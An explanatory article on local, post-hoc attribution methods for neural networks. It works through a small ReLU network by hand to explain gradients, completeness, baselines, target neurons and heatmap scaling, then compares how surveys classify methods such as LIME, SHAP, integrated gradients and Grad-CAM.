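# Local, post-hoc explanation methods for neural networks: how they are classified and what an attention map is

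## What a local, post-hoc explanation explains

A local, post-hoc explanation explains why a trained neural network produced a particular output for a particular input. It is post-hoc because it is produced after training and does not change the network. It is local because it covers a single case, such as one photograph or one sentence, and does not describe the network's behaviour in general. The explanation is usually a heatmap. If a network has labelled a photograph "dog", for example, the heatmap colours each pixel according to how much it contributed to that label.

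Researchers took up such methods in earnest after 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat its competitors by a wide margin at ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. In *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) gives two reasons why such networks need extra analysis after training. The computation from input to output is long and hard to follow, and the inputs, such as pixels, mean little on their own, whereas models that people can read directly tend to use variables such as age or heart rate.

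### The network as a function

A trained network is a function that applies a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations to numbers called input features and outputs other numbers. An image classifier takes pixel values and outputs one score for each class, such as "dog" or "cat". A language model takes a sequence of word pieces and outputs one score for every piece that could come next. Each score is the value of one output neuron.

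*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes a neuron, or unit, as a weighted sum followed by a non-linear function. The unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds another number called the bias, and passes the result through the non-linear function. Perhaps the most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Units sit in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

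Training sets the weights and biases. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compared the weights to knobs that define the machine's input–output function, and wrote that a typical system of the time had hundreds of millions of them. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, so the function no longer changes.

A network with three inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is small enough to work through by hand:

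h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2)

h2 = ReLU(x3)

A = 2·h1 + h2

B = h2 − h1

Suppose the input is (x1, x2, x3) = (2, 1, 2). The forward pass runs the network from input to output, starting with the hidden units. For h1 the sum is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, which is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and h1 = 1. For h2 the sum is x3, so h2 = 2. The outputs are A = 2·1 + 2 = 4 and B = 2 − 1 = 1.

Many explanation methods also need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of features, such as a black image. Here the baseline is (0, 0, 0). The sum inside h1 is then −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The value of h2 is also 0, and both outputs are 0.

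The ReLU in h1 makes this network harder to explain than a linear model. Jurafsky and Martin show that without non-linear functions, any stack of layers collapses into a single layer, in which every input has one constant weight on every output. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, explains linear regression by multiplying each feature's value by its coefficient. But h1 stays at zero until x1 and x2 together exceed 2, so the effect of x1 on A depends on the value of x2, and no single coefficient describes it.

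### Logits and probabilities

A and B are logits, the raw scores of the output neurons. They can be negative and need not add up to a fixed total. To get probabilities, a classifier applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. For A = 4 and B = 1, the powers are about 54.6 and 2.7, so A gets a probability of about 95% and B about 5%. At the baseline the two logits are equal, so each output gets 50%.

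Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the largest logit always has the largest probability. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* shows that softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. In the small network, A's logit is 3 higher than B's, which makes A about 20 times as probable as B (e to the power 3). The ratio would be the same if the logits were 104 and 101.

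A high logit for class A and a high probability of A can have different explanations, since the probability of A can rise merely because the logit of class B fell. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of scoring methods, take the logit of the chosen class as the quantity to explain. The output neuron whose value someone wants to explain is called the target neuron.

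### The gradient and the backward pass

A derivative measures how much a small change in one number affects another. If the derivative of an output with respect to some input is 3, raising that input by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each input.

A backward pass computes a network's gradients by working through the arithmetic of the forward pass in reverse. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the formula L = c(a + 2b), where a = 3, b = 1 and c = −2. In the forward pass, 2b is 2, adding a gives 5, and multiplying by c gives L = −10. The backward pass starts from L, which is c times the sum a + 2b, so increasing the sum by 1 changes L by −2. Increasing a by 1 increases the sum by 1 and therefore changes L by −2. Increasing b by 1 increases the sum by 2 and therefore changes L by −4. This matches a direct calculation, in which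 raising b from 1 to 1.01 changes L from −10 to −10.04.

Multiplying the effects step by step in this way is the chain rule of calculus, and it works for a network of any depth. A ReLU multiplies the gradient by 1 if its sum is positive and by 0 if its sum is negative. (At exactly zero the derivative does not exist, and Jurafsky and Martin set it to 1 by convention.) A gradient therefore does not show whether a larger change in the input might push a unit with a negative sum above zero.

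Developers built the backward pass for training. As LeCun and colleagues describe it, the gradient in training gives, for each weight, how much the network's error would change if that weight rose by a tiny amount, and training then shifts the weights to reduce the error. An explanation method keeps the weights fixed and computes the derivatives of the target neuron with respect to the input features.

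The main attraction of using a backward pass is speed. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* that a single backward pass covers the whole image, however many pixels it has. Altering the pixels one at a time requires a new run of the network for each pixel and can take several hours per image.

### Explaining afterwards, or building a model that people can read

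Some models need no separate explanation. For example, a hospital might estimate a patient's risk by adding points for factors such as age and a fast heart rate. A doctor can see why the total is high by checking the points for each factor. A small decision tree can be read in much the same way.

A network that classifies photographs of moles might label one of them malignant. It outputs a label and a score, but no reasons. A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, too many for a person to follow. A post-hoc method is a second procedure that someone runs on the trained network to find out, for instance, which part of the photograph raised the score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) concludes that the explanation is an output of the method, not of the model. The explanation can therefore be wrong about how the network reached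 its label even when the label is correct.

The usual reason for using models that people can't read is accuracy. Du, Liu and Hu (2018) wrote in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* that readable models may sacrifice some predictive performance, and Stefani and colleagues still regard opaque networks as necessary for complex image tasks.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model of about 8 billion parameters developed by Guide Labs. It has a layer of human-readable concepts just before the output, so each logit breaks down exactly into the contributions that feed it. The model came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This suggests that making a model readable reduces its performance less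 than previously thought. Below the concept layer, though, Steerling-8B is still a deep transformer (the standard design for language models), and finding out which input words led to an output still requires a scoring method. Most networks now in use have no such layer, so they can only be explained after the fact.

Critics object that a local, post-hoc explanation only approximates the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that an explanation completely faithful to the model would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. That seems right about explanations meant to stand in for the whole network. It has less force against a claim about one output, such as "this patch of the photograph raised the score", which can be true without reproducing the network.

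*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, criticizes post-hoc methods for relying on auxiliary approximations instead of the model's own computation. Some methods fit a simple substitute model and explain that, but the gradient is computed by differentiating the function the network itself computes. The doubtful step with gradients is inferring "this feature produced the output" from "a small change here would shift the output".

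### One case or all cases

Du and colleagues mention a self-driving car that does not brake for a stopped firetruck. An engineer investigating this incident wants a local explanation of what in those particular camera images kept the braking output low. Before the car goes on sale, the manufacturer would ask a global question, such as how the braking output varies with distance or lighting over all the roads in the test data. A partial dependence plot, which shows the model's average output against one input feature over a whole dataset, can help answer such global questions.

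According to Du and colleagues, global understanding helps users trust a model, while local understanding helps them trust a prediction. Neither can replace the other. Because of thresholds like the one in h1, a feature can matter a great deal for one input and not at all for another. An average over thousands of drives may hide the fault that mattered on one of them, and a correct account of the firetruck images doesn't establish whether the car will brake for the next obstacle. These categories are less distinct than their names suggest, but the firetruck and the points scale are clear cases.

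### Scores, and other forms of local explanation

A local explanation can take forms other than a set of scores. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the outcome, such as an income 4,000 higher. A rule gives feature values that determine the outcome regardless of the other features, for instance that two missed payments in the past year lead to refusal at any income. *Methods Overview* calls such rules anchors. An explanation by example compares the application with similar ones from the training data and shows how those turned out. A language model can also write a justification in prose. Sarpong and Commey distinguish all of these from feature attribution, the narrower problem of dividing one prediction into a contribution from each input feature. For the loan, that means one number for income, one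 for missed payments, and one for each of the other features.

The subject here is feature attribution. The list of numbers it produces is usually called an "attribution map" or "saliency map", and Stefani and colleagues use both terms. Here, "attention map" means this list of contributions, and "attention weights" means the numbers a transformer computes inside its attention layers to set how much each position draws on the others. Elsewhere, "attention map" often means a picture of those weights. For the small network, with A as the target neuron and (2, 1, 2) as the input, the map would consist of three numbers, one each for x1, x2 and x3, that together account for A's value of 4.

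## An attention map gives each input feature a contribution to one output neuron

### The definition

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a definition that later surveys repeat. A network takes an input x = (x_1, …, x_N) with N features and produces outputs S_1(x), …, S_C(x), one for each of its C output neurons. Someone chooses a target neuron c. An attribution method then computes

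R^c = (R^c_1, …, R^c_N)

where R^c_i is the contribution of feature x_i to the output S_c(x). Arranging these numbers in the shape of the input gives the map. For a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels, the map is a grid of 448 by 448 numbers, and for a sentence of twelve word pieces it is a row of twelve. Each target neuron has its own map, so a network with 1,000 classes has 1,000 maps for a single photograph.

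The survey *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) repeats the definition almost word for word. *Saliency Maps*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, uses the same notation for pixels, words and table columns.

Stefani and colleagues write the same idea as a function Φ, which they call an attribution operator. It takes a model f, an input x and a class c, and returns a map S = Φ(f, x, c) with a positive or negative score for every location in the image. Retraining the model or choosing a different image or class can change the map. So can using a different method, meaning a different Φ, with the same model, image and class. Neither definition specifies what a "contribution" is, and most of the differences between methods come from how they define it.

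### Sensitivity and contribution

In a linear model, S(x) = w_1·x_1 + … + w_N·x_N + b, the gradient with respect to x_i is w_i for every input. The gradient measures sensitivity, or how fast the output changes with x_i. The contribution of x_i, measured against a baseline of zero, is w_i·x_i, the amount the output would decrease if x_i were set to zero. A feature with a large weight and a value of zero therefore has high sensitivity but no contribution.

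Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments that grow into a capital of 1.05·x1 + 10·x2 after ten years. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar needs the sensitivities, 1.05 and 10, which favour the second investment. Now suppose that x1 was $100,000 and x2 was $1,000, so that the final capital is $115,000. Someone asking where this money came from needs the contributions, which are $105,000 and $10,000, and the first investment comes out far ahead. (The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000, evidently a slip, since the two must add up to $115,000.)

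Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones. The names are unfortunate, because both quantities concern a single input and so are local in the ordinary sense. The terms also appear in the *Neuron Attribution* documentation page for Captum, a library that computes such maps. There they describe the `multiply_by_inputs` setting, which switches some methods from one quantity to the other.

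Many published maps show gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input feature. Ancona and colleagues argue that people usually want an explanation to show contributions, and that sensitivities suit other tasks, such as finding the smallest change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. That seems right when the question is which parts of an input produced the output.

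Thresholds make the two differ more. In the small network at (2, 1, 2), the gradient of A is (2, 2, 1). Based on the gradient alone, lowering x1 from 2 to 0 should lower A by 4. A actually falls by only 2, because h1 reaches zero when x1 reaches 1 and stays at zero as x1 falls further.

### Completeness and joint effects

Contributions are complete if they add up to the difference between the target neuron's value at the input and its value at the baseline x′:

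R^c_1 + … + R^c_N = S_c(x) − S_c(x′)

Other papers call this property "summation to delta" or "efficiency". It means that the contributions account for the whole change in the output, with no part counted twice. In a linear model the contributions w_i·x_i satisfy it because the constant b appears in both outputs and cancels. In the small network, A is 4 at the input and 0 at the baseline (0, 0, 0), so the contributions in a complete map for A must add up to 4.

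Completeness fixes the sum of the contributions but not how it is divided among the features. We can see this by switching features from their baseline values to their actual values. Setting x3 to 2 raises A by 2 regardless of x1 and x2, so x3 has a clear contribution of 2. Setting only x1 to 2 brings the sum inside h1 from −2 to 0, and setting only x2 to 1 brings it to −1, so A stays at 0 in both cases. Setting both brings the sum to 1, so h1 is 1 and A rises by 2. Together, x1 and x2 therefore add 2 to A, although neither adds anything alone.

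Some rule has to share out this 2. Four simple candidates give four different maps:

| Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each feature alone to the baseline | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove each feature alone from the input | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Share the joint effect equally | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Share it in proportion to the features' values | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 4 |

Adding features one at a time misses their joint effect, and removing them one at a time counts it twice. The last two rules are both complete, and the network's computation doesn't determine which to use. Equal shares are reasonable because A needs both features to pass the threshold, but proportional shares are also reasonable because x1 supplied two of the three units in the sum. Well-known methods differ in the same way. Shapley values, a sharing rule from game theory, split the 2 equally here, while integrated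 gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, splits it proportionally.

A better scoring rule would not remove the problem, because one number per feature cannot record an interaction between features. Suppose someone wanted scores that correctly predicted the effect of removing any set of features. Removing either x1 or x2 alone lowers A by 2, so each would need a score of 2. But removing both also lowers A by 2, so their scores would have to add up to 2, not 4. More generally, Ancona and colleagues proved that, for the five methods they compared, the scores match the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model is linear or behaves as if it were linear on the task.

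Ancona and colleagues also found a case in a real network, trained to recognise handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, but a method that removes one pixel at a time did not. They then removed pixels in the order each method ranked them. The output changed faster at first under the one-at-a-time ranking, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking produced the larger change. They took this to mean that the one-at-a-time method better describes each pixel in isolation, and integrated gradients better describes many pixels acting together. The empty centre plausibly matters as a group of pixels, since no single blank pixel makes a digit a zero.

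### Choosing the target neuron

The same features can increase one output and decrease another. In the small network, x1 and x2 together add 2 to A and subtract 1 from B, while x3 adds 2 to both. If we split the joint contribution of x1 and x2 equally between them, the map for A is (1, 1, 2) and the map for B is (−0.5, −0.5, 2). A statement such as "x1 is important" is therefore incomplete without a specified output.

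Stefani and colleagues explain the class that the network predicted, unless they state otherwise. Ancona and colleagues say the usual target is the correct class. The two differ whenever the network is wrong. *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of an octopus that a network labelled "eel" with a probability of 70%. An engineer might want the map for "eel" to investigate what led to the error, and the map for "octopus" to investigate what evidence the network had for the right answer.

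A rival class can also be used to check an explanation method. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) explains one photograph three times, with "tiger cat", "boxer" (the dog breed) and "yellow lady's slipper" (an orchid) as targets. The orchid is the network's least likely class. According to Cai, a good method should not highlight the cat or the dog when the orchid is the target.

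In a language model, the target is typically the logit of one candidate for the next word piece. After "The capital of France is", the logits for "Paris" and "Lyon" each have their own map over the preceding words. The model computes new logits for every piece it generates, so an answer of fifty pieces involves at least fifty targets. The natural target for the question "why Paris rather than Lyon?" is the difference between the two logits. In the small network, A − B is 3, and its map with equal sharing is (1.5, 1.5, 0). The third feature contributes 0 because it raises both logits by the same amount.

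Captum can also compute an attention map for a neuron inside the network. Its documentation uses the example of an image classifier with a convolutional layer of 12 by 32 by 32 neurons. Each neuron has its own map over the input pixels, so one image has 12,288 possible maps for that layer. Such a map can show what made a hidden neuron respond, but not whether the neuron influenced the final output.

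### Logit or probability

For a given class, the target can be the logit or the probability. In the small network, x3 affects A's logit but not its probability, because the probabilities depend only on A − B, which equals 3·h1. A complete map of A's logit gives x3 half of the total, while a complete map of A's probability gives x3 zero and divides the rise from 50% to 95% between x1 and x2.

The gradients show the same thing. With two classes, the chain rule gives

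gradient of p_A = p_A · p_B · (gradient of A − gradient of B)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities. At (2, 1, 2) the gradient of A is (2, 2, 1) and that of B is (−1, −1, 1), so the gradient of p_A is about (0.14, 0.14, 0). Evidence that supports both classes equally cancels. With more classes, the subtraction involves an average over all the logits' gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities.

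The factor p_A · p_B is a drawback. It is about 0.045 here, but if A's logit exceeded B's by 10, it would be about 0.00005. When a network gives its answer a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that probability can be close to zero for every feature, including the ones that made the probability high.

Researchers disagree about whether to explain a network's probabilities or its logits. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for the probabilities, on the grounds that they are the network's intended outputs and the logits are only a step towards them. If the logits were the intended outputs, it argues, consistency would require training the network towards desired logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based maps changed considerably between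 the two targets and picked out the right region more accurately when they explained logits.

The localization result is useful but doesn't settle whether to explain a logit or a probability. Cai warns that several methods equate locating an object with explaining a decision, and a network may have based its decision on something else. The choice depends mainly on the question. A logit is suited to explaining what contributed to the "dog" score, while a probability is suited to explaining what favoured "dog" over all the other classes. When there is one obvious rival class, the difference between the two logits has the advantages of both, since evidence shared by the two classes cancels and the vanishing factor does not appear.

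### What counts as a feature

A network's inputs are often smaller units than the ones people care about. A colour pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue. A text model turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Ancona and colleagues computed a score for each of these numbers and added them up to get one score per pixel or per word. Their film-review classifier took up to 500 words with 32 numbers each, so adding reduced up to 16,000 scores to at most 500. Adding preserves completeness, but positive and negative scores can cancel. If a pixel's red value contributes 3, its green value 0 and its blue value −3, the pixel gets a score of zero, the same as a pixel that has no effect on the output.

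Using larger features can change which parts of the input a map highlights, as well as its level of detail. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey squares of different sizes and measured the effect on the output. The maps concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large, probably because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so covering a few of them removes little.

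Grouping features can also remove the problem of joint effects. If x1 and x2 count as a single feature, that feature contributes 2 to A, x3 contributes 2, and no sharing rule is needed. However, the map then no longer distinguishes x1 from x2.

### Choosing the baseline

Most networks need a number in every input position, so methods use a baseline. Sarpong and Commey list options including all zeros, the average of the data, a training example, and a blurred copy of the image.

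The choice of baseline can change a map greatly. Suppose the baseline for the small network is (1, 1, 0) instead of (0, 0, 0). A is still 0 there, so the total to explain is still 4. But x2 is 1 in both the baseline and the input, so it contributes nothing. Raising x1 from 1 to 2 now takes the sum inside h1 past the threshold by itself. The map for A becomes (2, 0, 2), with no joint effect left to share. Both maps are correct, because each explains why A is higher at the input than at the baseline used for that map.

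Zero is the usual baseline. Ancona and colleagues argue that it is roughly neutral because a network's outputs are often close to zero when all its inputs are, but they accept that the choice is arbitrary. They also point out that a feature may have the baseline's value by coincidence. If the baseline is black, for example, a pixel that is actually black looks the same as a missing one. A method that multiplies by the difference from the baseline therefore gives that pixel a score of zero, even if it is part of the object in the photograph, such as a black cat.

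Even the meaning of zero depends on how developers prepare the data. Ancona and colleagues rescaled their digit images so that the background was −1 and the pen strokes were 1. Zero then represents mid-grey, and the background is as far from the zero baseline as the strokes are. A blank pixel can therefore receive a large score, as in the empty centre of the digit 0.

### Signed or absolute scores

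The definition allows negative contributions, and real inputs have them. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels with negative scores, the target output increased. Some methods take the absolute value of each score or set negative scores to zero. Taking the absolute value hides whether a feature raises or lowers the output, and it breaks completeness. For B, the signed scores −0.5, −0.5 and 2 add up to B's value of 1, but their absolute values add up to 3.

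There is still a practical case for absolute values. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* found that gradient-based methods consistently depended on them, and used them for those methods in its later experiments. This may be because the signs are unreliable. Ancona and colleagues found that on Inception V3, a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods they tested were poor at predicting the sign of a contribution, and the maps were full of fine-grained noise. Discarding unreliable signs loses little information, but discarding the signs for a small network with clear positive and negative evidence loses a great deal.

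### From scores to a heatmap

To display a signed map, Ancona and colleagues colour positive contributions red and negative ones blue. For many image explanations, the program processes the map further, and each step discards information. It enlarges the map to the size of the photograph, sets negative scores to zero, rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1, and overlays the result on the photograph in colour.

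Enlarging the map matters most for methods that take their scores from a late layer of the network, where the grid is coarse. Grad-CAM, one such method, weights a convolutional layer's outputs by their gradients. In the experiments of Stefani and colleagues, it produced a 14 by 14 grid of scores for images of 448 by 448 pixels, so each score covered a block of 1,024 pixels. Interpolation smooths the transitions between blocks, so the heatmap seems to follow contours that the method never measured, and a bright area that stops at the edge of a bird's wing may do so partly by chance.

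Rescaling usually means min–max scaling, which Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification*, write as

norm(S) = (S − min(S)) / (max(S) − min(S))

Rescaling a map sets its lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. The maps for A, (1, 1, 2), and B, (−0.5, −0.5, 2), both become (0, 0, 1). The two heatmaps are therefore identical, and x1 and x2 look irrelevant in both, although together they supply half of A's value and reduce B's.

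The same scaling hides how large the scores were. Scores of 0.001 and 0.002 produce the same colours as scores of 100 and 200. As long as the scores differ, some part of the picture will have the brightest colour, even if the target is "orchid" and the photograph shows a cat and a dog. A colour bar with the original scores, along with the target's values at the input and the baseline, would let a reader recover most of what scaling removes.

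Stefani and colleagues deliberately discarded the negative scores because they were comparing maps with recordings of where people looked, which have no negative values. They then rescaled each map to sum to 1. The comparison therefore left out evidence against the predicted class, which is reasonable for a study of gaze but would be a serious omission in an explanation of a doubtful diagnosis.

### Three meanings of "attention map"

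These pictures go by several names. *Saliency Maps* also lists "sensitivity map" and "feature relevance", and *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) uses "explanation" instead. The name "attention map" has at least three meanings.

In the first sense, which is the one used here, an attention map is a heatmap of what influenced a prediction. In *Where is the Model Looking At?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) write that visual explanation methods generate attention maps to highlight the image regions that influenced a network's decision. Their examples include Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, and LIME, which covers parts of the image and observes how the output changes. They classify both as post-hoc, local explanation methods. One of their maps shows a network labelling a bird "Indigo Bunting" while responding to the leaves and branches around it. In *Neuron Abandoning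 Attention Flow*, Liao, Gao and Zhang (2024) similarly refer to "class-discriminative attention maps" and write c for the target class, as in the definition of R^c.

In the second, the map is part of the model. Gomez and colleagues studied networks that identify the developmental stage of human embryos from microscope images. Four of these networks had a built-in attention layer, which computes a weight for each region of the image and uses the weights to guide the decision. Gomez and colleagues call the resulting grid an attention map and contrast it with the maps that post-hoc methods produce for an ordinary network. Pictures of a transformer's attention weights are also maps of this kind, but researchers disagree about whether such weights explain the output.

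In the third, an attention map shows how strongly a network's internal neurons respond at each location. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, take a convolutional layer, which has many channels, each a grid of neuron values covering the image. At every location they add up the absolute values across all channels:

F_sum(A) = |A_1| + |A_2| + … + |A_C|

where A_i is the grid for channel i and C is here the number of channels. In a network trained to recognise faces, the middle layers responded most around the eyes, nose and lips, and the last layers responded to the whole face. Zagoruyko and Komodakis used the maps for training. They made a small "student" network imitate the maps of a larger "teacher", and in one test on small photographs this cut the student's error rate from 8.77% to 7.93%. *Label-guided Attention Distillation for Lane Segmentation* (2023)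 later applied the same kind of map to finding lane markings on roads.

This formula doesn't include a target neuron, so it gives the same picture for every class. It also counts a strong response as important even if that response has no effect on later layers or is evidence against the predicted class. In the small network, the hidden neurons have the values 1 and 2 whether we are explaining A or B, although h1 raises A and lowers B.

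Authors don't always distinguish these meanings. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also use "attention map" for gradients with respect to the input and for heatmaps of individual classes. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) classifies gradient-based heatmaps and LIME as "attention based explanations", although neither requires an attention layer.

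## How the methods are classified

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute an attention map. Surveys usually classify them along several axes. Stefani and colleagues use five: when the explanation arises, how much of the model's behaviour it covers, what access to the model the method needs, what form its output takes, and how it computes that output.

### The five axes

Timing separates post-hoc explanations from ante-hoc (or intrinsic) ones, which come from a model that people can read directly, but the distinction is not strict. Speith (2022) points out in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* that a decision tree can grow too large for anyone to understand, so that it also needs post-hoc methods. A person may still be able to trace one classification through such a tree, so a model can be readable locally but opaque globally.

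Attention weights are hard to place on this axis. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* both list them as intrinsic, since a transformer computes them in its forward pass. But combining the weights of a dozen layers into a single map is a separate step that happens after the forward pass.

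A method's scope is local or global, and some classification schemes add a level in between, such as a group of similar cases. Model-agnostic methods need access only to the model's inputs and outputs, while model-specific methods need access to something inside the model, such as gradients. The explanation can be a set of feature scores, a text or a selection of examples. Methods also differ in mechanism. Perturbation methods alter the input and measure the change in the output, surrogate methods fit a simpler model to the network's outputs, and propagation methods send values backward through the layers.

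Timing, access and scope are not fully independent, though the pathology review calls them so, because a method's place on one axis can limit its place on another. An intrinsic explanation, for example, depends on the design of one particular model, so it cannot be model-agnostic. Speith therefore applies the access axis only to post-hoc methods. Some methods also have more than one place on an axis. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, gives the example of hybrids that use feature scores to guide the search for a counterfactual.

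### The main methods on these axes

The table classifies seven widely used methods. LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation, and attention rollout combines a transformer's attention weights.

| Method | What it does | Timing | Scope | Access | Output | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Covers one part of the input at a time and records the change in the output | Post-hoc | Local | Inputs and outputs | Score per covered part | Perturbation |
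| LIME | Fits a linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input | Post-hoc | Local | Inputs and outputs | Score per feature | Perturbation and surrogate |
| SHAP | Averages the effect of adding a feature over all orders of adding them | Post-hoc | Local | Depends on the version | Score per feature | Depends on the version |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient between baseline and input, then multiplies by the difference between them | Post-hoc | Local | Gradients | Score per feature | Propagation |
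| LRP | Divides the output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn | Post-hoc | Local | Weights and neuron values | Score per feature | Propagation |
| Grad-CAM | Weights a convolutional layer's outputs by their gradients and adds them up | Post-hoc | Local | Layer outputs and gradients | Coarse grid of scores | Propagation, down to that layer |
| Attention rollout | Multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together | Disputed | Local | Attention weights | Score per position | Combination of forward-pass values |

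All seven methods are local and six are clearly post-hoc, so scope and timing define the subject but hardly distinguish the methods from one another. The methods differ mainly in access (whether they need the network's internals) and mechanism (how they produce an explanation). These two criteria overlap heavily, because sending values backward through the network always requires access to its internals, while altering only the inputs does not.

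A method's name may not be enough to classify it, as the versions of SHAP show. KernelSHAP, the general version, needs only a model's inputs and outputs and fits a linear model to them. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees, and DeepSHAP passes values back through a network's layers. All three compute or approximate Shapley values, but in different ways.

Attention rollout uses only the attention weights, which are the same whichever class someone wants to explain, so it gives the same map for "dog" and "cat". Because a contribution is defined for a chosen output neuron, this is a serious gap, but none of the five axes covers it.

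### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that proposed or discussed taxonomies of explanation methods. The papers broadly shared the distinctions between ante-hoc and post-hoc, model-agnostic and model-specific, and local and global methods. They otherwise followed four approaches, and Speith suggests a different audience for each.

Some papers sort methods by functioning, meaning how they get information out of the model. Samek and Müller's 2019 taxonomy, for instance, separates methods that perturb the input, those that exploit the model's structure, and those that combine explanations from other methods. This classification suits people who are developing new methods and want to know which principles are already in use.

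Classifying methods by the kind of explanation they produce suits people who must choose a method for an application, since they usually know what kind their users need. McDermid and colleagues mostly take this approach in their 2021 taxonomy, distinguishing feature importance, surrogate models and examples. A loan applicant can probably understand a list of important features, but a surrogate model is useful mainly to someone who knows how to probe it.

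The conceptual approach uses separate dimensions, as in the five axes above. Speith recommends it for an overview of the whole field and for work across disciplines, because anyone can add a dimension for a particular purpose. However, the dimensions can become too numerous to give an overview, as with Sokol and Flach's list of more than 30, which does describe a method thoroughly.

Mixed taxonomies start with timing and access, and then divide methods into explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Speith considers them best for newcomers because they combine the main distinctions and cover many methods, but warns that the four categories overlap and that LIME plausibly belongs in all of them. LIME fits a simpler model, scores features, can show the scores as a picture, and explains a single case. Newcomers are the least likely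 to notice the overlap, so the recommendation seems doubtful.

Two of the four mixed taxonomies also have no category for model-specific methods that give local or visual explanations. But integrated gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM are all model-specific and local, and people usually display their results as heatmaps.

Even taxonomies with similar categories differ in where they place some methods. Speith's clearest example involves integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's value with its value at a baseline and passes the differences back through the layers. McDermid and colleagues class integrated gradients as gradient-based and DeepLIFT as perturbation-based, while Samek and Müller put integrated gradients under perturbations and DeepLIFT under methods that exploit structure. Both classifications are defensible, since integrated gradients computes gradients at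 a series of altered inputs and DeepLIFT uses the network's layers to compare two inputs. They conflict because each taxonomy puts a method in only one category.

Classifying methods by output format also produces odd results. Vilone and Longo label SHAP numerical and integrated gradients visual, although both return one number per feature, which a program can print or display as a colour.

Speith proposes a combined taxonomy that keeps the conceptual dimensions and adds functioning, result and output format. A method can have several values on one dimension, so LIME can count as both a surrogate and a feature-relevance method. Speith also suggests a searchable database of classified methods and a decision tree for choosing among them. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had already merged the terms of more than 50 surveys into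 one taxonomy. Merged taxonomies make it easier to translate between surveys, but they keep any faults in the original dimensions.

### Faults in the axes

Søgaard (2022), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, examined ten taxonomies and found each of them redundant, incomplete or inconsistent.

Some axes repeat others. Carvalho and colleagues classify methods as intrinsic or post-hoc, and also by whether the explanation comes before, within or after the model. "Within" means intrinsic and "after" means post-hoc. "Before" covers data analysis, which involves no model, so the other axes cannot apply to it. The access axis also partly repeats the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc, since every model-agnostic method is post-hoc.

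Other axes mix categories of different kinds. Zhang and colleagues list examples, attributions, rules and hidden semantics as types of explanation. Rules and examples are forms that an explanation can take, but hidden semantics concerns a part of the model, namely what the units inside the network represent. If an analyst studied hidden units and reported the findings as feature scores, the method would fall under both hidden semantics and attributions.

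Søgaard's most basic objection is to the term "post-hoc". It means after the prediction for a local method, such as computing the gradient once a network has labeled a photograph, and after training for a global method, such as a probing classifier. A probing classifier is a small model that researchers train on a network's hidden values to find out what information they contain. If they trained it during the last round of the network's own training, it would be unclear whether to call it intrinsic or post-hoc.

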